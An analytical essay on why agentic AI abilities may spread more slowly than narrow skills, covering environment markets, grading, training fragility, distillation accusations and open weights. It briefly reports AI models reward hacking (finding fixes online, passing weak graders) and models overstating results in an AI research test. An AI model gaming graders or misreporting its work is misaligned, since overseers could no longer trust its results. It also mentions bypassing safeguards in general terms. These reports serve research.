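| Environments | Tens of thousands of coding tasks, and tools for building more | The leaders' own collections, and most tasks from other professions | Secrecy |
| Grading | General principles and many known ways of cheating | The leaders' graders and checks | Lack of publication, and some skill that is hard to write down |
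| Stable training | Algorithms, many settings and some complete programs | The leaders' methods, and most failed experiments | Lack of publication, and difficulty in absorbing what is public |
| Harness | Complete harnesses that anyone can use | How the leaders train their models to work with theirs | Lack of publication |
| User feedback | Very little | Records of customers' work | Secrecy |

Secrecy about environments and user feedback protects data more than ideas. Someone who left a leading developer for a rival could describe the practice tasks, but the rival would still have to build them.

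### What environments cost and why good ones are scarce

The best public account of the market for environments comes from Barber and Denain, who published it through Epoch AI in January 2026. They gathered information from 18 people at environment suppliers, leading AI developers and newer AI companies, half of them in calls and half in writing. The sources gave these prices, except for the first, which comes from SemiAnalysis:

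| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Supply contract | Often hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

A well-funded follower could afford any one of these, but perhaps not as many as the leaders buy. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Even at $2,000 each, that would pay for 500,000 tasks, though fewer if they came with exclusive rights.

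Money doesn't guarantee good tasks. Several interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more. One supplier's founder said experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. A researcher called it "grunt work" to motivate contractors and make sure they weren't simply using a language model to write the tasks. Another complained that many suppliers' copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

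Grading is a large part of the problem because models find ways to get high marks without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking. A model asked to repair a program might find the solution online or in a later version of the program stored in the project's files. Suppliers have to revise a grader many times before it stops rewarding such tricks.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. A model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. The right difficulty therefore depends on the model, and tasks that have become too easy for a leader's model may still suit a follower's.

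Some of this work takes judgement that is hard to write down. One researcher thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might know better than an AI researcher what current models can almost do. But anyone who pays for the product can get that experience, so it is a poor source of lasting advantage. The rest is mostly management and checking, which can also be hard to copy, as the badly run nuclear programmes showed. But these skills are different from secret engineering knowledge.

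The interviews also contain one piece of direct evidence for the second premise. A founder said that trailing developers tended to prefer worked examples, which a model can imitate, because large-scale trial-and-error training was hard to get running. This suggests that trailing developers lack something besides tasks. However, this is one supplier's impression, and suppliers benefit when customers believe that good environments are scarce.

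### How much hidden details were worth in mathematics

The clearest measurement of the value of unpublished details comes from mathematics. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to match the results DeepSeek had achieved with trial-and-error training. The team came mainly from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They started from the same open-weight, 32-billion-weight Alibaba model that DeepSeek had used, and ran the same test, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition.

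The team's first attempt, a plain version of DeepSeek's published algorithm, scored 30%, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported. The team concluded that DeepSeek might have left out critical details, and cited seven other papers describing similar difficulties.

Yu and colleagues found several faults in how the algorithm worked in practice, and corrected them one at a time:

| Change | Problem it addressed | Score after the change |
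|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | The model lost marks for sound reasoning that ran too long | 36% |
| Let unlikely choices of words gain probability faster | The answers were becoming nearly identical | 38% |
| Penalise excessive length gradually | A sudden penalty gave the model a confusing signal | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, instead of every answer | Each token in a long answer counted for too little | 42% |
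| Replace problems that the model always or never solved | These problems taught it nothing | 50% |

Together, these small corrections added 20 percentage points. Yu and colleagues beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether its engineers had made the same corrections, so the 17-point shortfall doesn't exactly measure what DeepSeek withheld. Some of it may reflect a poor first attempt.

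The experiment supports the idea that unpublished details matter, but it also shows that the lead they protect can be brief. Yu and colleagues dated their paper 17 March 2025, eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and published their code and data so that later teams would not have to search for the same corrections.

This result is weak evidence for the second premise because competition mathematics is a narrow skill. If hidden details can be worth 17 points there, they would slow the spread of agentic capabilities more only if agents depended on them more than narrow skills do, or depended on details that take longer to rediscover.

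### Fragile training in agents

Reports on agents describe the same kind of fragility, but usually without a score that shows how far an outsider fell short. One of the most detailed is Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026), which describes three small problems with large effects:

- **Inconsistent selection.** At each step, GLM-5 picks out the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant. Some fast routines for doing this could make different selections from the same input, and the model's performance collapsed after a few steps of training. A slightly slower routine that always made the same selection solved the problem.
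- **Changed tokens.** If a training program rebuilds the model's output from finished text, it may divide the text into tokens differently. It can then credit or blame the wrong action. Z.ai kept a record of the original tokens instead.
- **Crashes.** The isolated computers in which agents practise, called sandboxes, sometimes crash through no fault of the model. Z.ai recorded why each attempt failed and discarded the crashes, so that the model would not learn from false failures.

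Inconsistent selection affected reasoning as well as agents. The other two problems are more serious for agents, because their training involves many programs running at once and a long record of actions. This gives the second premise some support, because agents have more places where a small mistake can spoil the training. But Z.ai has published all three problems, so a follower can now avoid them without discovering them independently.

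Developers can even pass on a solution that they do not fully understand. DeepSeek's engineers had trouble with sudden jumps in the model's errors during the first stage of training. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), they published two techniques that prevented the jumps, but said they could not fully explain why the techniques worked. Readers can follow the written instructions, whereas the builders of the TEA laser had to see a working one before they could copy a detail that nobody understood. The jumps occurred before any agent training began, so preventing them would also help a developer who is training a model for narrow skills.

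Other developers have published less. *DORA* (2026) describes a system for large-scale trial-and-error training, but calls its code "currently confidential" and says the idea is clear enough for others to reproduce. Yu and colleagues' experience suggests that reproducing a system may take considerable work even when the idea is clear.

The nearest agent counterpart to the mathematics experiment concerns environments. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, complained that companies' systems for building coding environments were opaque and that the cost excluded most academic groups. They then built and published a large collection of their own, called OpenSWE:

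1. They collected about 572,000 proposed changes to public software projects.
2. They used AI agents to turn suitable changes into 45,320 working environments, at a cost of $891,000.
3. They spent another $576,000 having models attempt the tasks, and filtered out those that were impossible or too easy.
4. This left about 9,000 good environments and 13,000 worked solutions.

The filtering cost almost two-thirds as much as the construction and left only a fifth of the environments. This fits the interviewees' view that quality is the bottleneck. One rejected task required checking a long identifying code, but its grader passed solutions that checked only the first seven characters. Another revealed the answer by naming the file and the text to change.

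The good environments cost about $160 each, slightly less than the cheapest tasks in the interviews. After training on the worked solutions, an older Alibaba model with 72 billion weights scored 66.0% on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI later measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5, but the comparison is rough because the harnesses differed. So an academic group spent about $1.5 million and got most of the way to the leaders' scores on a short public test of coding agents.

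This is weaker evidence about longer tasks. It also doesn't cover trial-and-error learning, the hardest part of the training, because the model only imitated successful solutions.

### What followers have made public

Open collections of coding tasks have grown quickly. SWE-Gym, the first public collection of its kind, had 2,400 tasks from 11 software projects, according to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025). Its successor SWE-smith, built by adding bugs to working programs, had about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, according to *Confucius Code Agent* (2025). OpenSWE draws on 12,800 projects, so its tasks are much more varied than SWE-smith's, although it is no larger.

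*SWE-Master* (2026) presents a coding agent trained on four of these collections. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia's researchers used two collections together with OpenHands, an open-source harness.

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) points out that most of these collections depend on existing projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so it is hard to get a balanced range of skills from them. The collections offer even less practice in the professional fields where Lambert expects the longest lags.

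Chinese developers have also described their agent training in some detail. *Kimi K2* (2025) outlines Moonshot's system for producing agent tasks, and Moonshot released the trained weights of a later model with *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Z.ai reported building more than 10,000 software environments in nine programming languages and released the training program it used for GLM-5. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists 90,000 tasks for coding agents alone.

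DeepSeek has published the most detailed explanation of the infrastructure for training agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that supplies sandboxes for its agents. A single training job can request 32,000 sandboxes at once. The sandboxes must keep their files and running programs while the model decides what to do next, and must survive interruptions to the training. One unit of the system has about 160 machines and can run more than 380,000 sandboxes at the same time.

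Moonshot worked on a similar scale. It used 51 million sandboxes to train Kimi K3 and made its sandbox software public, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

These publications remove the obstacle of secrecy, but their contents are still difficult to absorb. A team would need skilled engineers to rebuild DeepSeek's system and a lot of hardware to run it. One unit has 30,000 processor cores and about 250 terabytes of memory, not counting the specialised chips that train the model. For a small team, the cost may be a bigger obstacle than anything missing from the paper.

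Companies trailing the leaders also keep some training data private. Z.ai, for example, trained partly on private problem sets and on questions it developed with outside suppliers. Published reports can therefore save a rival many failed experiments, but they don't let it repeat the whole training.

Harnesses are easier to share. Z.ai published a simple rule under which the harness keeps only the five most recent tool results in the model's working text. This raised GLM-5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 55.3% to 62.0%. The rule requires no change to the weights, and any developer can now try it.

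A follower can also use a leader's harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used its own harness to test the model's coding and Claude Code to test the model's work with images. Rivals can also copy the paper's list of steps DeepSeek took to prevent cheating on coding tests, such as limiting internet access and deleting the history of earlier changes.

### Does practice at coding help with other work?

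Several developers report that what a model learns from coding carries over to other tasks, which would make the shortage of public environments outside coding matter less. Trial-and-error training on coding tasks improved MiMo-V2-Flash at mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks. Fu and colleagues found gains of up to 12 points in mathematics and 5 in science after training on worked solutions to coding tasks.

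Simpler training can also improve agents. Nvidia's researchers found that training a model to repair software without acting as an agent improved its performance as an agent. This supports Brown's view that reasoning models and agents rest on the same foundations, and makes a sharp difference in unpublished know-how less likely.

The model in *K2-Horizon*, which was closer to the leading models in agentic work than in expert-level science, also did well outside coding. It beat both GPT-5.6 versions in the comparison on a set of banking tasks, and one of them on a broad test of tool use. These results count against the second premise, but the tests are public and the developer ran the comparison, so a private test of professional work might give a different result.

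### Computing power, money and customers

The main rival explanation is that the leading developers stay ahead because they have more computing power. Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. More computing power lets a developer train larger models and give them more trial-and-error practice, but most of the spending goes on experiments to find out what works.

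Developers also acquire know-how through experiments, so the two explanations overlap. Yu and colleagues found their corrections by running the training repeatedly. A team with ten times the computing power could have tested many more ideas in the same eight weeks. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Ho takes this as a sign that they cannot simply copy what the leaders have learned, but it could equally mean that they are paying to rediscover it.

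A general shortage of computing power would delay followers at everything, so it can explain a longer lag for agents only if agents need more computing power than narrow skills do. They probably often do, because the model has to attempt each task many times during training and each attempt can involve many steps. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimated that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each training task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

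Total budgets also support this. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. That is far more than the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments, even allowing for the difference in size between the companies. Followers can partly make up for having less computing power by using it more efficiently. According to codepointer, Kimi K3's more efficient design freed the computing power that Moonshot used for agent training.

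A tenfold shortage of computing power does not always mean a long delay. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computation to train R1 as OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview and still matched several of its scores. But DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked, and reasoning models mostly demonstrate narrow skills.

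Companies can also buy know-how directly. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Ho adjusts for the cost of living. The higher pay helps the leading companies keep experienced staff and attract people from rivals.

Customers give a developer things that neither money nor skill can fully replace. Cursor, for example, can use records of its users' work to create training tasks. Software companies also know their own products best, and some have formed partnerships with leading AI developers. Anthropic works with Benchling on biology software, and OpenAI works with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help to create environments or tasks, but do not know the details. Other companies refuse access, including Amazon, which has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search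 company, over its shopping agent.

A lack of realistic training data could explain a long lag in professional work even if every training method were public. A follower that knew how to train an accounting agent would still need realistic accounts to train it on. But the lead would then depend on contracts and customers, and could shrink as the follower won customers of its own.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

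Either unpublished know-how or limited computing power could explain a longer lag for agents, so cases where only one of them changes would be more informative than the lag itself.

| Event | Expected if know-how is the main obstacle | Expected if computing power is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A new developer buys as much computing power as the leaders, but hires none of their staff | It catches up on exams well before it catches up on agents | It catches up on both, apart from the time needed for training |
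| Experienced agent engineers join a developer with little computing power | Its agents improve sharply | Its agents improve only a little |
| A developer publishes its full method for training agents | Rivals' agents improve without extra computing power | Rivals' agents improve little until they buy more |
| The gap in computing power widens, but staff and publications stay the same | The lag for agents changes little | The lag grows most for tasks that need the most computing |

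Few real cases cleanly separate the effects of computing power and unpublished knowledge. Meta has plenty of computing power, but it also recruited heavily from rivals, so success could be due to either. In April 2026 Ho thought it was too early to judge the result. Ho also thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the amount of computing that went into them. If so, computing power is not enough on its own, but this doesn't show that what xAI lacked was specific to agents.

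The race to copy o1 is only slightly more helpful as evidence. Several developers released reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power. Ho has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. Even if true, this fits either explanation, because Anthropic had both skilled staff and ample computing power.

The publications by DeepSeek and Moonshot offer a more practical test. If unpublished engineering is the main obstacle, developers who adopt these systems should see their models improve at agent tasks without a large increase in computing power, and improve more at those tasks than on exams. Testers would need private tasks, including some outside coding, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they used. If the agents improved only at coding, the most likely obstacle in other fields would be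 a lack of environments and customers. If they barely improved at all, a lack of computing power would be the better explanation, unless the published systems had left out something essential.

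## How followers obtain the ability anyway

The argument's third premise, that followers have no easier way to get the same ability, is false as stated. Followers learn from their rivals' announcements and papers, hire experienced staff, buy training environments from the leaders' suppliers, and train on the leaders' outputs (distillation). Agentic abilities could still spread more slowly if these routes saved followers more work on narrow skills than on agents. Distillation probably does, but buying training environments helps mainly with agents.

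| Route | What the follower gets | Speed | Helps more with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing that something works | A target, and a hint about the method | Months, including training | Probably narrow skills |
| Papers and code | Parts of the recipe | Weeks for small corrections, a year or more for new designs | Both |
| Open weights | The whole ability, at the level of that model | Immediate | Both |
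| Hiring | Secrets and judgement | Immediate for secrets, longer for judgement | Agents, if they depend more on know-how |
| Buying environments | Practice material | Often later than the leaders | Agents |
| Leaked harness code | The software around the model | Immediate | Agents |
| Distillation | Part of the ability | Days to start collecting data, months to train | Probably narrow skills |
| AI doing the engineering | Skilled labour | Immediate | Unclear |

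### Knowing that something is possible

DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI had said that it trained its model with reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. But it hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek therefore knew what performance was possible and the general approach, but had to work out the details itself.

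Anson Ho of Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which Roger Bannister first ran in 1954 and another runner soon matched. Knowing that the effort is worth making is especially useful to a developer with too little computing power for many failed experiments. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that catching up is cheaper than inventing the next approach, and that this helps explain how Chinese developers do so much with so little money.

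A developer that already knows the method still has to train a model, which Ho supposes might take three months. On that assumption, DeepSeek had only about 40 days to work out the method, unless it had begun work on reasoning before OpenAI's announcement.

R1 may not be a pure example of this route. In September 2026, US agencies accused DeepSeek of having distilled American models since late 2024, when it was still developing R1.

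Rivals probably learn less from seeing a good agent than they did from seeing o1. From o1, they could infer one main change, more reinforcement learning. When an agent completes a long task, outsiders cannot tell how much of its success comes from its environments, its harness or a better base model. Even so, by Cloutier and colleagues' measurements, open-weight models matched the first leading agents in 4.8 to 6 months, which is not much longer than R1 took to match o1.

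### Papers and open weights

Followers can learn parts of the recipe from published papers, and some parts spread much faster than others. Yu and colleagues needed only eight weeks to publish corrections to DeepSeek's training method. Changes to a model's basic design take longer because a developer usually has to train a new model from scratch to use them. Lambert traces part of Kimi K3's design to Gated Delta Networks, an idea introduced in late 2024. The idea took about a year and a half to reach frontier-scale models.

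Such improvements help with both narrow skills and agents. Moonshot says its new design, together with better training and data, made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into ability. But the leaders read the same papers, as Ho points out, so open publication does not necessarily narrow the gap.

Developers who download a model's open weights get its whole ability at once. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights with tools for running agents on a large scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. However, developers who download a follower's model only reach that follower's level. Kimi K3's release helped developers who were behind Moonshot, but did not bring Moonshot closer to Anthropic or OpenAI.

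### People who change jobs

Toner (2026), who was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, pointed out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an important secret about training may fit into a few sentences. A rival can learn such a secret in one conversation. Toner also pointed out that researchers often take these secrets to new employers and other countries.

Experienced staff also bring judgement, so hiring them should help followers most with the abilities that depend most on know-how. If the second premise is right, those are agentic abilities.

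The leaders can pay a junior research scientist about $350,000 a year, by Ho's figures, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But some people move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI. Lohn (2026) says in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that the Chinese government has used both incentives and coercion to bring researchers to China, and that US policies that put off foreign researchers have helped this effort.

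Chinese developers seem to rely mostly on people who learned the work in China. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, discuss their visit to several of these developers in April 2026. Brand describes teams of 200 or 300 researchers, all in their mid-twenties. Few people that young can have spent long at a leading American developer. This is only a visitor's impression, but it suggests that a follower can build a strong team without hiring many experienced people from the leading developers.

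Know-how also moves between followers. Li Kuan trained models and prepared training material for Alibaba's Qwen before founding UniPat, a training-data company, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). A supplier like this can share what its staff learned at one developer with all its customers.

### Buying practice material

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) writes that the top six Chinese developers pay American data companies over $500 million a year. Dagher wants the US government to stop these sales.

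The figure of roughly $500 million, from a Forbes report of 5 August 2026, is uncertain. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the estimate, based on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers a broad range of data services, with no separate figure for environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

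Reports about individual suppliers suggest that the trade is substantial but much smaller than the leaders' own spending. AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor, one of the best-known suppliers, got about 2% of its revenue from Chinese developers in the second quarter of 2026. Even if the estimate of $500 million is right, the six developers spend an average of about $83 million each on all kinds of data, a small fraction of what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments.

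An environment contains experts' judgement about what a job involves and what counts as doing it well, but neither the ability itself nor the full recipe for training it. For one set of tests, Mercor had 256 professionals, with an average of almost 13 years' experience, spend five to ten days building simulated firms. Buying their work, like buying a finished TEA laser, lets the customer benefit from skills that its own staff lack.

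Suppliers can sell professional material that is missing from public collections, which seriously challenges Lambert's expectation of long lags in law, accounting and healthcare. Tencent, for example, had reportedly prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

It is less clear how much these purchases have helped so far. SemiAnalysis wrote in January 2026 that access to environments from the American supplier Surge AI had "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. But CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking improved only modestly on an earlier DeepSeek model. Lambert and Brand saw little use of outside data on their visit in April, and heard about more buying only in July. Brand suspects the developers had not told them everything.

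Chinese suppliers are now building the same kind of business, and Huxiu puts them six months to a year behind Silicon Valley. They have quality problems too, and developers have blacklisted some for selling messy data. A follower can therefore buy much of what it cannot build, though perhaps later than the leaders, and it still needs the computing power to train on what it buys.

### Leaked code

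In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code leaked by accident. Lohn assumes that Chinese developers studied the code closely and noticed a routine meant to spoil models built to copy the product.

The leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights, so it was useful mainly for building agents. Its value was probably modest, because complete harnesses were already public and the code does not show how Anthropic trains its models to work with the harness.

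### The accusations of distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that use a rival's model without permission.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported unauthorised distillation in February 2026, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail, describing more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic traced them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, partly by matching details of the requests to members of staff.

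In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies and three others. The table combines Anthropic's account with The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | US agencies, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges, on reasoning and grading | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
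| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million, on tool use, coding, computer use and vision | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million, on agentic coding and tool use | Took reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
| Alibaba | Not named | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | Not named | Took reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
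| Z.ai | Not named | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The targets suggest followers expect distillation to help with agents as well as narrow skills. They can also move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The US agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. They said DeepSeek's widely reported training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of data it had obtained this way. They said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

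China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's report includes no response to the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

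Anthropic is not a neutral witness, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. But Chinese researchers have described the practice themselves. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Two of the papers show how the technique can serve both narrow skills and agents:

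- **Reasoning.** In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and using them to build training examples for an Alibaba model.
- **Agents.** In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described using plans written by GPT-4o to help train a smaller model. The smaller model learned to coordinate several agents working on programming problems.

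These papers confirm that distillation is in use, but not that the six companies did everything the US agencies allege.

### How much distillation is worth

The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried, not how much its model improved. The best public evidence on the benefit comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several smaller Alibaba models. Ho gives these results, where the size is the number of weights the model uses at each step:

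| Model | Size | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (competition maths) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

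The 7-billion-weight model almost matched R1 on MATH but scored 22 points lower on GPQA. Ho calculates that distillation cut the computing needed in the first stage of training severalfold for GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more for MATH. The benefit varies greatly even between these two narrow skills.

Ho tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computing power needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power without closing it. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size with a sixth as many training tokens. Ho treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit because distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training. Distillation doesn't necessarily require much data. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

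Lambert, by contrast, thinks that distillation contributed to Kimi K3 to "a relatively small degree" at most. Lambert and Brand give three main reasons for doubting its importance:

1. The strongest abilities now come from reinforcement learning, and distillation mostly helps to prepare a model for that stage.
2. Researchers working with public data have not found that the strongest model makes the best teacher.
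3. If training on outputs were enough, any developer could match Kimi K3 by distilling it, and none has.

Ho and Lambert disagree less than it seems. Ho estimates how much computing power distillation could save, while Lambert judges how much of one model's success it explains. Lambert also accepts that distillation can move a follower ahead by a few months in a specific field. The whole lag is only about three to seven months, so distillation could close most of it in that field.

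Others also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled" and suspects that it does better on tests than in practice.

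Kimi K3 does well on popular tests but is weak in security and mathematics. The Decoder suggests that this could be a sign of distillation, but the same pattern would appear if Moonshot had put most of its effort into coding. Telling the two apart would require training the same model with and without a rival's outputs. Brand doubts that any company will publish such a comparison, because it would reveal how the company got the outputs.

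### Why agents may be harder to distil

The solution to a maths problem is a single piece of text, which a student model can learn to imitate. In a long task, however, each action changes what happens next. If the student makes a mistake that its teacher never made, it reaches a situation that its examples do not cover.

Suppose a student imitates each step correctly 99% of the time but cannot repair its mistakes. It will succeed at a one-step task 99% of the time, but at a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Halving its per-step error rate to 0.5% would raise that to 61%. Real agents can often recover from errors, but learning to do so usually takes practice on their own mistakes, so the follower still needs environments and reinforcement learning.

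A follower could also use a leader's model to grade its own model's attempts. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues that this makes distillation more valuable as reinforcement learning becomes more important. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for grading, which gives the idea some support.

Lambert replies that a large training run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them all with a leading model would be too slow and expensive. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover less than 1% of a run with 20 million attempts. But followers can also use the leaders' models to create tasks, and Anthropic says that some distillers try to generate tens of thousands of them.

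Distillation works for some agents. Fu and colleagues trained a model to make short software repairs purely by imitation, but no comparable public result shows that imitation alone can produce an agent that works for many hours. Distillation therefore probably works better for narrow skills, but nobody has measured how much better.

### AI doing the engineering

If AI models could do the work of experienced engineers, followers would no longer need to hire those engineers or rediscover what they know. Agents already do part of this work. For example, they built Fu and colleagues' coding environments.

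Research judgement seems harder to automate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a more direct test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

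A follower only has to reproduce something that already exists, which is easier than inventing a new method. Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method, which made their position more like a follower's. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from that exposure rather than from the models being newer.

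For now, this route may help the leaders more, because they have the strongest models and the most computing power to run them. Ho expects them to use both to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap. Followers can use open-weight agents, but these are several months behind.

In the longer run, AI could make know-how easier to pass on. Lohn observes that companies are writing down their engineers' experience so that agents can use it. If the leading AI developers do the same, knowledge that used to spread only through people and practice will increasingly be stored in files, and a single leak could give much of it to a rival.

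## What the lag means for proliferation

A long lag in agentic ability mainly holds back organisations that want to train their own agents. People who only want to use an agent can wait until a developer publishes the weights of a capable one, which has recently happened about three to seven months after the best closed models reached the same level.

### Builders and downloaders

A rival developer has to build environments, write graders and keep a large training run stable, and missing know-how can slow each of these. Someone who downloads finished weights skips them all. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), before large language models became important. He noted that training a complex algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, but that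 the trained algorithm takes far less to run and spreads like other software.

How long downloaders must wait therefore depends on the fastest developer willing to publish its model. If only one of ten followers learned to train a good agent and published it, the other nine could run it the same day.

People who download a model still need hardware, money and some skill in directing it. They need little money, since a full run on AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Skill matters more, but agentic ability reduces how much of it a user needs. A good enough agent plans the steps of an attack and recovers from its own mistakes, while a model that only answers security questions leaves the user to carry out the attack. So if agentic ability spreads slowly, unskilled users will wait longer for the ability that would help them most.

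Open-weight agents have not yet reached that point. Kimi K3 finished AISI's network in only one out of ten runs, and AISI notes that its networks lack the active defenders and security tools that a well-protected company would have.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI says developers permanently lose these options once they release the weights, and that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

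The difference already shows in tests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the security tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can still fix these weaknesses.

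### States, companies and small groups

A government that wants its own frontier model needs the know-how to build one, but in China's case know-how may not be the main obstacle. Anthropic writes that Chinese developers have "world-class talent" and that a shortage of computing power limits them. This diagnosis suits Anthropic's support for export controls on chips, although the company also had an incentive to stress know-how, which would have flattered its own engineers. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec said in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* that China runs models it has not made public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

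Most other governments buy access to AI models or download them. They have a reason to prefer downloading, because customers can lose access, as foreign users did in 2026 when the US government barred them from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that such bans may push countries towards Chinese models.

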